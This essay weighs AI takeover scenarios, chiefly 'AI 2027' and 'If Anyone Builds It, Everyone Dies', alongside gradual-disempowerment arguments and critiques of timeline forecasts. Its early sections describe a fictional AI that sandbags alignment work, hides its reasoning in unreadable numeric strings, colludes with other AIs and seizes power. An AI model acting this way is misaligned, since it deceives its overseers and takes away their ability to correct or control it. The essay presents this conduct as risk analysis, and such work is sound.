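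If this is right, developers learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or scheming. If a schemer would pass every test, a pass doesn't change the odds. If a schemer has a one-in-ten chance of failing each test, ten passes raise the probability that the AI is aligned from 50% to about 74%. That calculation treats the tests as independent, but an AI that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so the real gain is smaller.

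The conceptual part of this claim is strong, because a capable planner with long-term aims would have reason to wait. It is much less certain that the planner could keep up the pretence. Agent-4 fails to do so. Monitors find that it does some alignment work better when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its tasks require. Researchers have seen partial versions of such behaviour in real models, mostly in tests designed for the purpose.

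Hiding is also easier when nobody can read the system's reasoning. Early in the story, the models write their reasoning in English. OpenBrain then lets them pass long strings of numbers to themselves instead. These could carry more than 1,000 times more information, but people can't read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. Such clear statements of what would change the ending are rare in both works.

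In their online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares add that tests on weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones. They compare relying on such tests to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus asks why there should be such a sharp division between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone. If abilities grow in small steps, developers can use each generation to check the next. If research is suddenly 50 times faster, the steps may be too large for that, so the argument about testing depends largely on the argument about speed.

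### Why nobody stops

Any company that pauses alone loses its lead, and the danger remains if its rivals continue. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's oversight committee faces this problem in October 2027. It thinks it can protect the American lead during a pause only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both options look extreme. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring, and the story branches at this point.

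Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same problem in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. An OpenAI researcher who sees the danger may reason that OpenAI would carry on without them, and Google without OpenAI, so quitting would cost them a large salary and save nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this but think it explains less than cynics suppose. They give more weight to ordinary optimism, a culture accustomed to enormous risks, and people who repeat the arguments without really believing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, at least 10,000 times lower.

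The competitive argument is also weaker than it looks, because winning the race is no better than losing it if both sides' AIs would be misaligned. Racing makes sense only for someone who thinks their own AI is more likely to turn out well, or who doubts that misalignment is the main danger. By November 2027 in the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders answer, "Why stop when we are winning?" At that point the story depends on America's leaders choosing to race, since nothing forces them to.

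Kraus argues that society would respond to the dangers of AI long before superintelligence arrived. Job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps a bioterrorist attack would alarm people, who would then demand laws. He therefore finds the book's story of Sable unrealistic. Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing and its world has no meaningful AI laws. The real world already has some, such as the European Union's AI Act. The book's online reply, that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", is too short to be convincing.

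*AI 2027* deals with this objection better because the public does react. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, OpenBrain's net approval falls to minus 35%, and Congress issues subpoenas after the leak. The government then joins in running the company, and the new committee votes to continue anyway, though two members switching sides would have reversed the vote. *AI 2027* evidently treats this step as depending on particular people's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares must think so too, since they use the last part of their book to ask governments to stop.

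### Taking power and keeping it

Chapter 6 of the book argues that humanity would lose a conflict with superintelligence. We can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of such a conflict. Machines could think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes, while a human takes about 20 years to grow up.

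The chess analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A decent amateur will beat Stockfish if enough of its pieces are removed, and against an AI, humans would start with the power stations, the armies and the laboratories. Kraus notes that people could make each of the obstacles in Sable's way harder to get past, for example by tightening security at biology labs. An AI would also need time for experiments before it could build new weapons. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book "smuggles" its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This objection has some merit. If superintelligence means being better at inventing, planning and plotting than everyone put together, then calling an AI superintelligent already assumes most of its victory. The open questions are whether anyone can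 build such an AI and how far its advantage would go in a world where others hold the resources.

One answer is that the AI may not need to be so clever. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs with merely human abilities could win if there were enough of them, because their numbers and resources could quickly rival those of human civilisation. Another answer is that people might hand over the resources themselves. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence through good advice and traded favours, and *AI 2027* says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. The American and Chinese governments then build special economic zones for its factories because each fears the other, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

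To stay in control after killing everyone, an AI would have to run the power stations, repair its machines, mine quartz and turn it into chips without human help. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* calls this self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". *AI 2027* is consistent with this constraint. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could still shut it down then, and humanity is killed only after robots run the economy. An AI that only wanted control could act sooner, because people could keep running the power stations for it.

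Other AIs might also obstruct a takeover. By the time superintelligence exists, there could be billions of capable AI agents that don't want one system to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to make a deal among themselves and leave humans out, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Kraus notes that such a deal requires most of the agents to be misaligned. Even imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

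### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill people, such as medicine.

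They also think this slowness would expose a dangerous system. Nobody gives an untested machine an important job, so an AI would first have to prove itself in many small ones, and a badly misaligned AI would fail at some of them. They regard detecting an AI that only pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem for which developers have many tools.

This only slightly weakens the early part of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain uses its best models inside the company, where it has no regulators to satisfy and no customers to retrain. It matters much more from late 2027, when Agent-5 needs an army and factories and gets both within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognize that institutions are slow. In their scenario, the Defense Department takes a long time to adopt AI in 2026, and even in 2028 new medicines move through the regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. But they expect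 governments that fear a rival to suspend the rules, as governments did in the Second World War when they converted car factories to make tanks and planes.

So the disagreement is about how governments would behave under threat, an empirical question on which history offers some evidence. Wartime conversion shows that institutions can move quickly, but not that generals would hand over their decisions to a system only a few months old.

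### What the takeover plot can lose

The table shows which kind of claim each premise mainly is, and what remains of the plot if it is false.

| Premise | Kind of claim | The plot without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up | Empirical | Can still end badly, but people have years longer to notice and respond |
| Training produces aims nobody chose | Mainly empirical | No takeover by AI, though the people who control the AI could still seize power |
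| The system behaves well while weak | Conceptual as to motive, empirical as to ability | Ends badly only if people ignore clear warnings |
| Competition prevents a pause | Empirical, about people | Needs developers who are careless or overconfident |
| A superior system can take and keep power | Conceptual that ability helps, empirical how much | AI causes serious harm, but people regain control |

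The plot needs an AI with unwanted aims and some way for it to gain power. A fast takeoff, a race or a perfect deception can be removed, at least if the other two remain. Superintelligence is also optional if large numbers of human-level systems would be enough. Showing that AI research will speed up only slowly therefore refutes the dates in *AI 2027* but leaves most of the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* intact.

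### The plot without a villain

In the second kind of story, adoption itself does the damage, even when it is slow. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described an early version in a 2019 post called *What Failure Looks Like*. In its first half, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and investors see profits on paper while they lose real control of their companies. Each system does well by its own measure, and human judgement gradually loses influence over society's direction. In the second half, which is closer to a takeover, training produces some systems that seek influence, and many of them fail at once during a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack, in ways people can't reverse.

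*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradual half further. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because they have always needed people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies sell coffee to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that destroys the communities that hold it tends to die out with them.

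AI could remove that need. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't. Labour law, minimum wages and payroll taxes make people expensive to employ, while AI has few equivalent costs. People who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, which makes employers more willing to automate it. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is often true of states that rely on oil revenue. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived.

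Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would move the problem from one to the other. If AI took everyone's job, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them. The companies would also have the wealth to influence politics and public opinion in their favour.

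They describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to human needs. In the more severe one, AI outbids people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

This plot drops most of the takeover premises. It doesn't require a sudden speed-up, secret aims or a single superior system, and each AI may do exactly what its owner asks. It keeps the premise of competition but extends it from AI companies to every employer and government. It also needs three new claims: that institutions serve people mainly because they need their work, that AI can replace nearly all of that work, and that people won't or can't reverse the process in time. The last two are empirical, while the first is a theory about history for which the evidence is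 mixed. For example, governments look after pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners also vote and have children who work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. It therefore needs different remedies from a takeover by a system like Agent-4. Making each AI obedient would help against Agent-4, but it wouldn't stop thousands of firms from replacing their staff with obedient AI. Addressing that would mostly require managing how AI enters society and making sure that people could still meet their basic needs.

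### Would people revolt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this story leaves out how people would respond. By his account, all the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe make matters worse, and in none of them do people see what is happening, organise and push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces may be better placed to organise than they were, since many will be skilled professionals. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. Europe, China and the United States would also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the decline need not be worldwide.

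Jedlička is right that the gradual story is too smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and they argue that it may fail. An automated army might obey orders that human soldiers could refuse, such as firing on a crowd. A government with enough AI could also spot unrest early and stop it before it spread. Jedlička's own examples give them some support, because the machine-breakers revolted and lost.

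The outcome depends a great deal on timing, because strikes work while employers need workers and mutinies work while governments need soldiers. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that happens, most people would not have a strong reason to revolt until they were already losing the power to do it successfully.

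Jedlička's best answer is that people can act on the harm they expect before it happens, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they struck partly for protection against AI. His term "social singularity" means the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. A prediction of disempowerment could then help to prevent it. He doesn't claim that it would. Governments might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment or an AI takeover could still happen. He also thinks events might follow the gradual story for years before unrest broke out with almost no warning.

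## Where the dates and numbers come from, and how they have held up

The year in *AI 2027* predates the model that supports it. Kokotajlo's own median for broadly superhuman AI was 2027 when the team began work in early 2024. Eli Lifland, who specialised in the timelines forecast, described Kokotajlo's reasoning in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, in which they have to plan, notice their mistakes and change course. Because companies had done little training on such tasks, he thought a few more rounds of scaling might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) that, on existing trends, AI systems would take until after 2027 to max out.

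The timelines model came late in the project. By then, moving the story to 2028 or making the takeoff twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. Lifland says the timelines and takeoff forecasts were "mainly" an explanation of the team's reasoning, though they helped to space out the milestones within 2027. They also helped lower his own median for broadly superhuman AI, from the mid-2030s a year before publication to about 2031.

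The model is therefore best read as an argument for a date the lead author already believed in, so its agreement with the story isn't an independent reason to expect superhuman AI in 2027.

### From task lengths to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, forecast when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

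Their simpler method extends a trend found by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Since the start of 2024 they had doubled about every 3.5 months, but that figure comes from only a few models.

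Next, the forecasters need a target, which is the horizon at which an AI would be a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose 10 years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work and the people it timed weren't top experts. To reach Jurkovic's target, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to about 250 hours, a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings.

If every doubling takes the same time T, then n doublings take:

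n × T

If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction a, they take:

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

Lifland and Jurkovic set a at 10% and T at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's two trends. The table shows how long ten doublings from March 2025 would take using their value of T and each of METR's two, assuming no help from AI.

| First doubling | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% shorter |
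|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 35 months (February 2028) | 23 months (February 2027) |
| 4.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 7 months | 70 months (January 2031) | 46 months (January 2029) |

The earliest and latest dates are almost four years apart, though all six use the same starting point and the same target. The effect of changing the target also depends on the shape of the curve. Lifland's target of ten years of work is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's target of a month and a half. The harder target adds 28 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but only about 8 months if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

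Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times stay constant, 45% that they shrink and 10% that they grow. His case for shrinking is that a worker who can finish a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many. He also argues that an AI better than people at everything would have no longest task, so the curve must eventually go to infinity. That may be right, but it doesn't establish when doubling times start to shrink. Lifland told AXRP that this uncertainty is one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with people's wild disagreement about the target.

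The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the model then adjusts for research uplift, the speedup from AI that helps with research. As in the story, uplift applies only to algorithms, which account for half of progress, so with an uplift of 3, ten months of progress take five. In their simulations, uplift starts slightly above 1 and rises to a median of 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) when the superhuman coder arrives. They also add a few months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than they release.

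Running this thousands of times with different values gave Lifland a median of August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. He put more weight on a second method, "benchmarks and gaps", which gave December 2028. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for whatever those tasks leave out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, so both expected the superhuman coder later than it arrives in the story.

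### What critics found in the model

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist. It mainly criticizes the shrinking curve. As the number of doublings grows, the term (1 − a)^n in the formula approaches zero, so the total time can never exceed T ÷ a, which is 45 months with the forecasters' values. At the 2024 pace of research, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, however weak the AI was at the start. When a Reddit user ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

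Titotal grants that a curve can be a reasonable approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. But the forecasters gave little reason for preferring this curve, and they fixed the 10% without allowing for any uncertainty. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 results about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months of work. Titotal then drew six curves and gave a plausible excuse for the results each one missed. The arrival of superhuman coders on these curves ranges from mid-2026 to never.

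The write-up also differed from the code. It described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had picked themselves. A graph in *AI 2027* had not come from the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later shared updated versions of this graph as a check on the forecast. Lifland told titotal that the graph was meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. After plotting simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

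Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for the corrections but kept their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that their model was still the best available and challenged others to produce a better one. They first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't move their median much, but later edited the reply to say that the criticisms might.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, mostly in response to another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to better account for diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more research than the last. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the gaps method. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. In their example, the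 code gave an uplift of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This is fair, because an acceleration that is only just beginning would hardly show up in that data, but it also means the data can't be the reason for expecting one. Lifland and Jurkovic now say at the top of their forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and readers should have treated it that way from the start.

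The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, is more careful but just as sensitive to its inputs. METR researcher Thomas Kwa reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) that changing one of its 33 parameters, how fast doublings shrink, can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research and that the remaining human work sets the pace. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 99%, research goes 100 times as fast. Kwa's median for reaching 99% is 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

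Doubts about the shrinking curve apply to the 2027 date in particular. A model without the curve still gives a date within about six years of the story's.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic had also asked forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates. FutureSearch adapted the gaps method and got 2032. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, it then moved its overall median to 2033, mainly because governments might intervene and AI companies might suffer setbacks or might not prioritize superhuman coders.

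Much of the difference came from how much harder FutureSearch thought real work would be than a benchmark. Lifland allowed 6 months of progress for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, while FutureSearch allowed about 18. In RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, but an engineer on a real project has no such score. AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts, so some of the agents' success came from making small changes and seeing what scored better.

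*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the gaps method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so each time AI closes the known gaps, they discover new ones. One respondent there accepts the warning but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. FutureSearch and Lifland had both allowed time for gaps they hadn't thought of, but FutureSearch allowed nearly three times as much.

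FutureSearch's forecasts are a partial check on the authors' forecasts. Its forecasters chose their own numbers but used a version of the same model, so any mistake in the model's structure would have affected their forecasts too.

### Grading the early chapters

Kokotajlo had made forecasts before *AI 2027*, in his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and "basically reasonable" is hard to check.

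The new scenario allowed a stricter test because it contained numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the story's pace.

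Overall, they put the pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. The slowest measures included SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Research uplift was also behind, largely because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimates for the end of the year were about where the scenario had begun. They thought probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies reveal so little about this.

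OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most measures of computing power were on schedule.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with typical simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the wrongly drawn graph. Anyone who used the published graph to follow progress would have concluded that AI was falling behind, even though progress closely matched the model the graph was supposed to show.

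The overall figure also depends on how the authors combine the measures. Averaging within categories first, and then across categories, gives 58–66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they were never very unsure about how many chips companies would buy, and they want to know how capable those chips will make AI. This is a good reason, and it led them to choose the less flattering score.

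The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the story's pace, it would begin after 25 months, in May 2027, and at 58%, after 36 months, in April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 65%, which gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

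They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace. Coding agents did become popular in 2025, while agents for shopping and other errands did not. But they conceded that some of the claims were easy, since a few passages described things already true at publication. They also found one clear miss. They put the real leader's advantage over its American rivals at 0 to 2 months, whereas OpenBrain leads by 3 to 9 months in the story.

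### How other people's predictions compare

A score of 65% is hard to interpret without other people's scores for comparison. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

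They forecast benchmark results well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench they predicted 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Like *AI 2027*, they were too high on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They were furthest off on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

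So the scenario's predictions for 2025 weren't unusually good or bad. A crowd with similar expectations made some of the same mistakes, but the scenario's revenue forecast was much more accurate than the crowd's.

In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch reviewed the story itself after a year. It had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025 but now saw "an unnerving number of parallels". In the story, the leading company's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model instead of releasing it. In the story, OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly for similar reasons, but not until January 2027.

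Other parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused certain military terms, and a federal judge then blocked the designation. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, but the story's prediction was about a company's treatment of its own staff, not a government blacklisting a company. Anyone who searches a long, detailed story for events that resemble the news will find some. FutureSearch acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many details were right, and notes that China, which has a leading role in the story, had done little that was visible.

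It moved its own forecast by one year, from 2032 to 2031. This seems about right for evidence of this kind.

### How the authors' own dates have moved

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's. By January 2026, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

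Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's forecast and mid-2030 as Lifland's. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in yearly revenue nine months after its release. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he now thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. If time horizons kept doubling every 4 months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

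In August the team tried to depend less on time horizons by adding two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The programming method assumes that the extra work AI makes possible, measured as the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers 2 times faster, that the extra work was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times faster. The extra work must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

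The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees estimated their own at about 4 in an internal survey. If the true figure was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. METR thinks its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so timing one task at a time no longer measures how much they get done.

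All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the numbers for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different forecasters would be. The team also admits that its members may have been biased towards results they already believed.

The team also graded the scenario again and found that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The figure rose from 65% partly because the team dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, where reality had been slowest. The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the next one, in which the Chinese government merges its AI companies' efforts and prioritizes acquiring chips, had not. The largest numerical error was again about public concern. In comments on the forum copy of the update, Lifland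 and colleagues discussed whether public concern belonged in the score, since AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace.

By then the overall forecasts were slightly earlier than in April. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were no closer together than before, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". If two people share a model and see the same evidence but still disagree about as much as they did at the start, the evidence probably has little bearing on what they disagree about.

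The team also now predicts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down and the milestones arrive late as a result, the forecasts won't have been wrong.

### Is AI research speeding up?

The period of fastest progress in the story depends on AI accelerating AI research, and most of the direct evidence for that comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median user in the company's research department got 56 times more text and code out of its Codex agents in June 2026 than in November 2025. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

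These figures show heavy use but don't measure how much faster research goes. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research, and that the company's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed human help at least once.

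That last figure suggests that AI agents can do better on benchmarks than in real work. The host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, put the leading time horizon on METR's tasks at about 14 hours for a 50% success rate. At OpenAI, agents often needed help with shorter tasks than that, even when they eventually succeeded. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's requests often have neither. A forecast that treats METR's hours as hours of AI research will therefore give too early a date, unless its target is high enough to make up for the difference, as Lifland tried to ensure with his target of ten years.

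Estimates of research uplift itself are rougher still. *AI 2027* puts it at 1.9 by the end of 2026. In his note for METR, Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which in his model means an uplift of 1.3 to 2. In an early survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically said that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this implied an uplift well below 2 for research as a whole, because experiments still need chips. Neither Kwa's estimate nor theirs comes from timing researchers at work.

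### What a good start says about the ending

By late 2026, *AI 2027* had a respectable record on AI capability and a mixed one on governments and the public. That record doesn't make the rest of the story much more likely, because the early chapters mostly extended trends, and people who disagreed about the future extended them in much the same way. In the AI Digest's survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them later, so we can't use their scores to tell which group is right about the 2030s.

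Suppose a reader gives the takeover ending a 20% chance. The reader also thinks the early capability predictions would have a 90% chance of coming roughly true if the world were heading for that ending, and a 60% chance if it were not. After seeing them come true, the reader should raise the 20% to about 27%. The rise is small because rapid progress also fits futures in which training produces well-behaved AI or governments step in.

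The later chapters depend on claims that no benchmark measures. One is that Agent-4 will have aims of its own. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given the particular aims in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and data on revenue or time horizons should not change that estimate. Another is that a committee will see warning signs and carry on. The 2025 results are only indirect evidence for or against this second claim. If the leading company is at most two months ahead of its American rivals, it has less room to pause than OpenBrain did. But China has no national project, so the race with China is less urgent than in the story.

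The chapters on takeoff will be tested before the chapters on takeover. In the story, research uplift reaches 4 when coding is fully automated and about 50 six months later. If coding is automated but uplift stays near 4, the story will have been right about coding and wrong about takeoff. If uplift does reach 50, the dates will have held up, but that won't show whether the systems doing the research are misaligned. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026 that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

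## How likely a detailed story can be

A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely, because all the steps have to happen. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

The condition about earlier steps matters. Nobody can sensibly estimate the chance that a committee votes to keep using Agent-4 without assuming a world in which Agent-4 exists. For two events, the calculation is:

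P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

P(B, given A) can't be more than 1, so P(A and B) can't be more than P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the two events are related. A ninth step with a 95% chance would lower the 17% to 16%. Adding details that don't affect the ending also lowers the story's probability. If the committee could as easily have voted 7–3 or 8–2 as 6–4, specifying 6–4 cuts the 17% to under 6%.

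The rule also applies to *AI 2027*. The full story includes Agent-4's particular aims, which the team gave a 10% or 20% chance, so the story can't be more likely than that.

### Why a better story can seem more likely

People often break the conjunction rule when the extra detail fits what they have been told. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Another group chose which of the two they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still made the same mistake.

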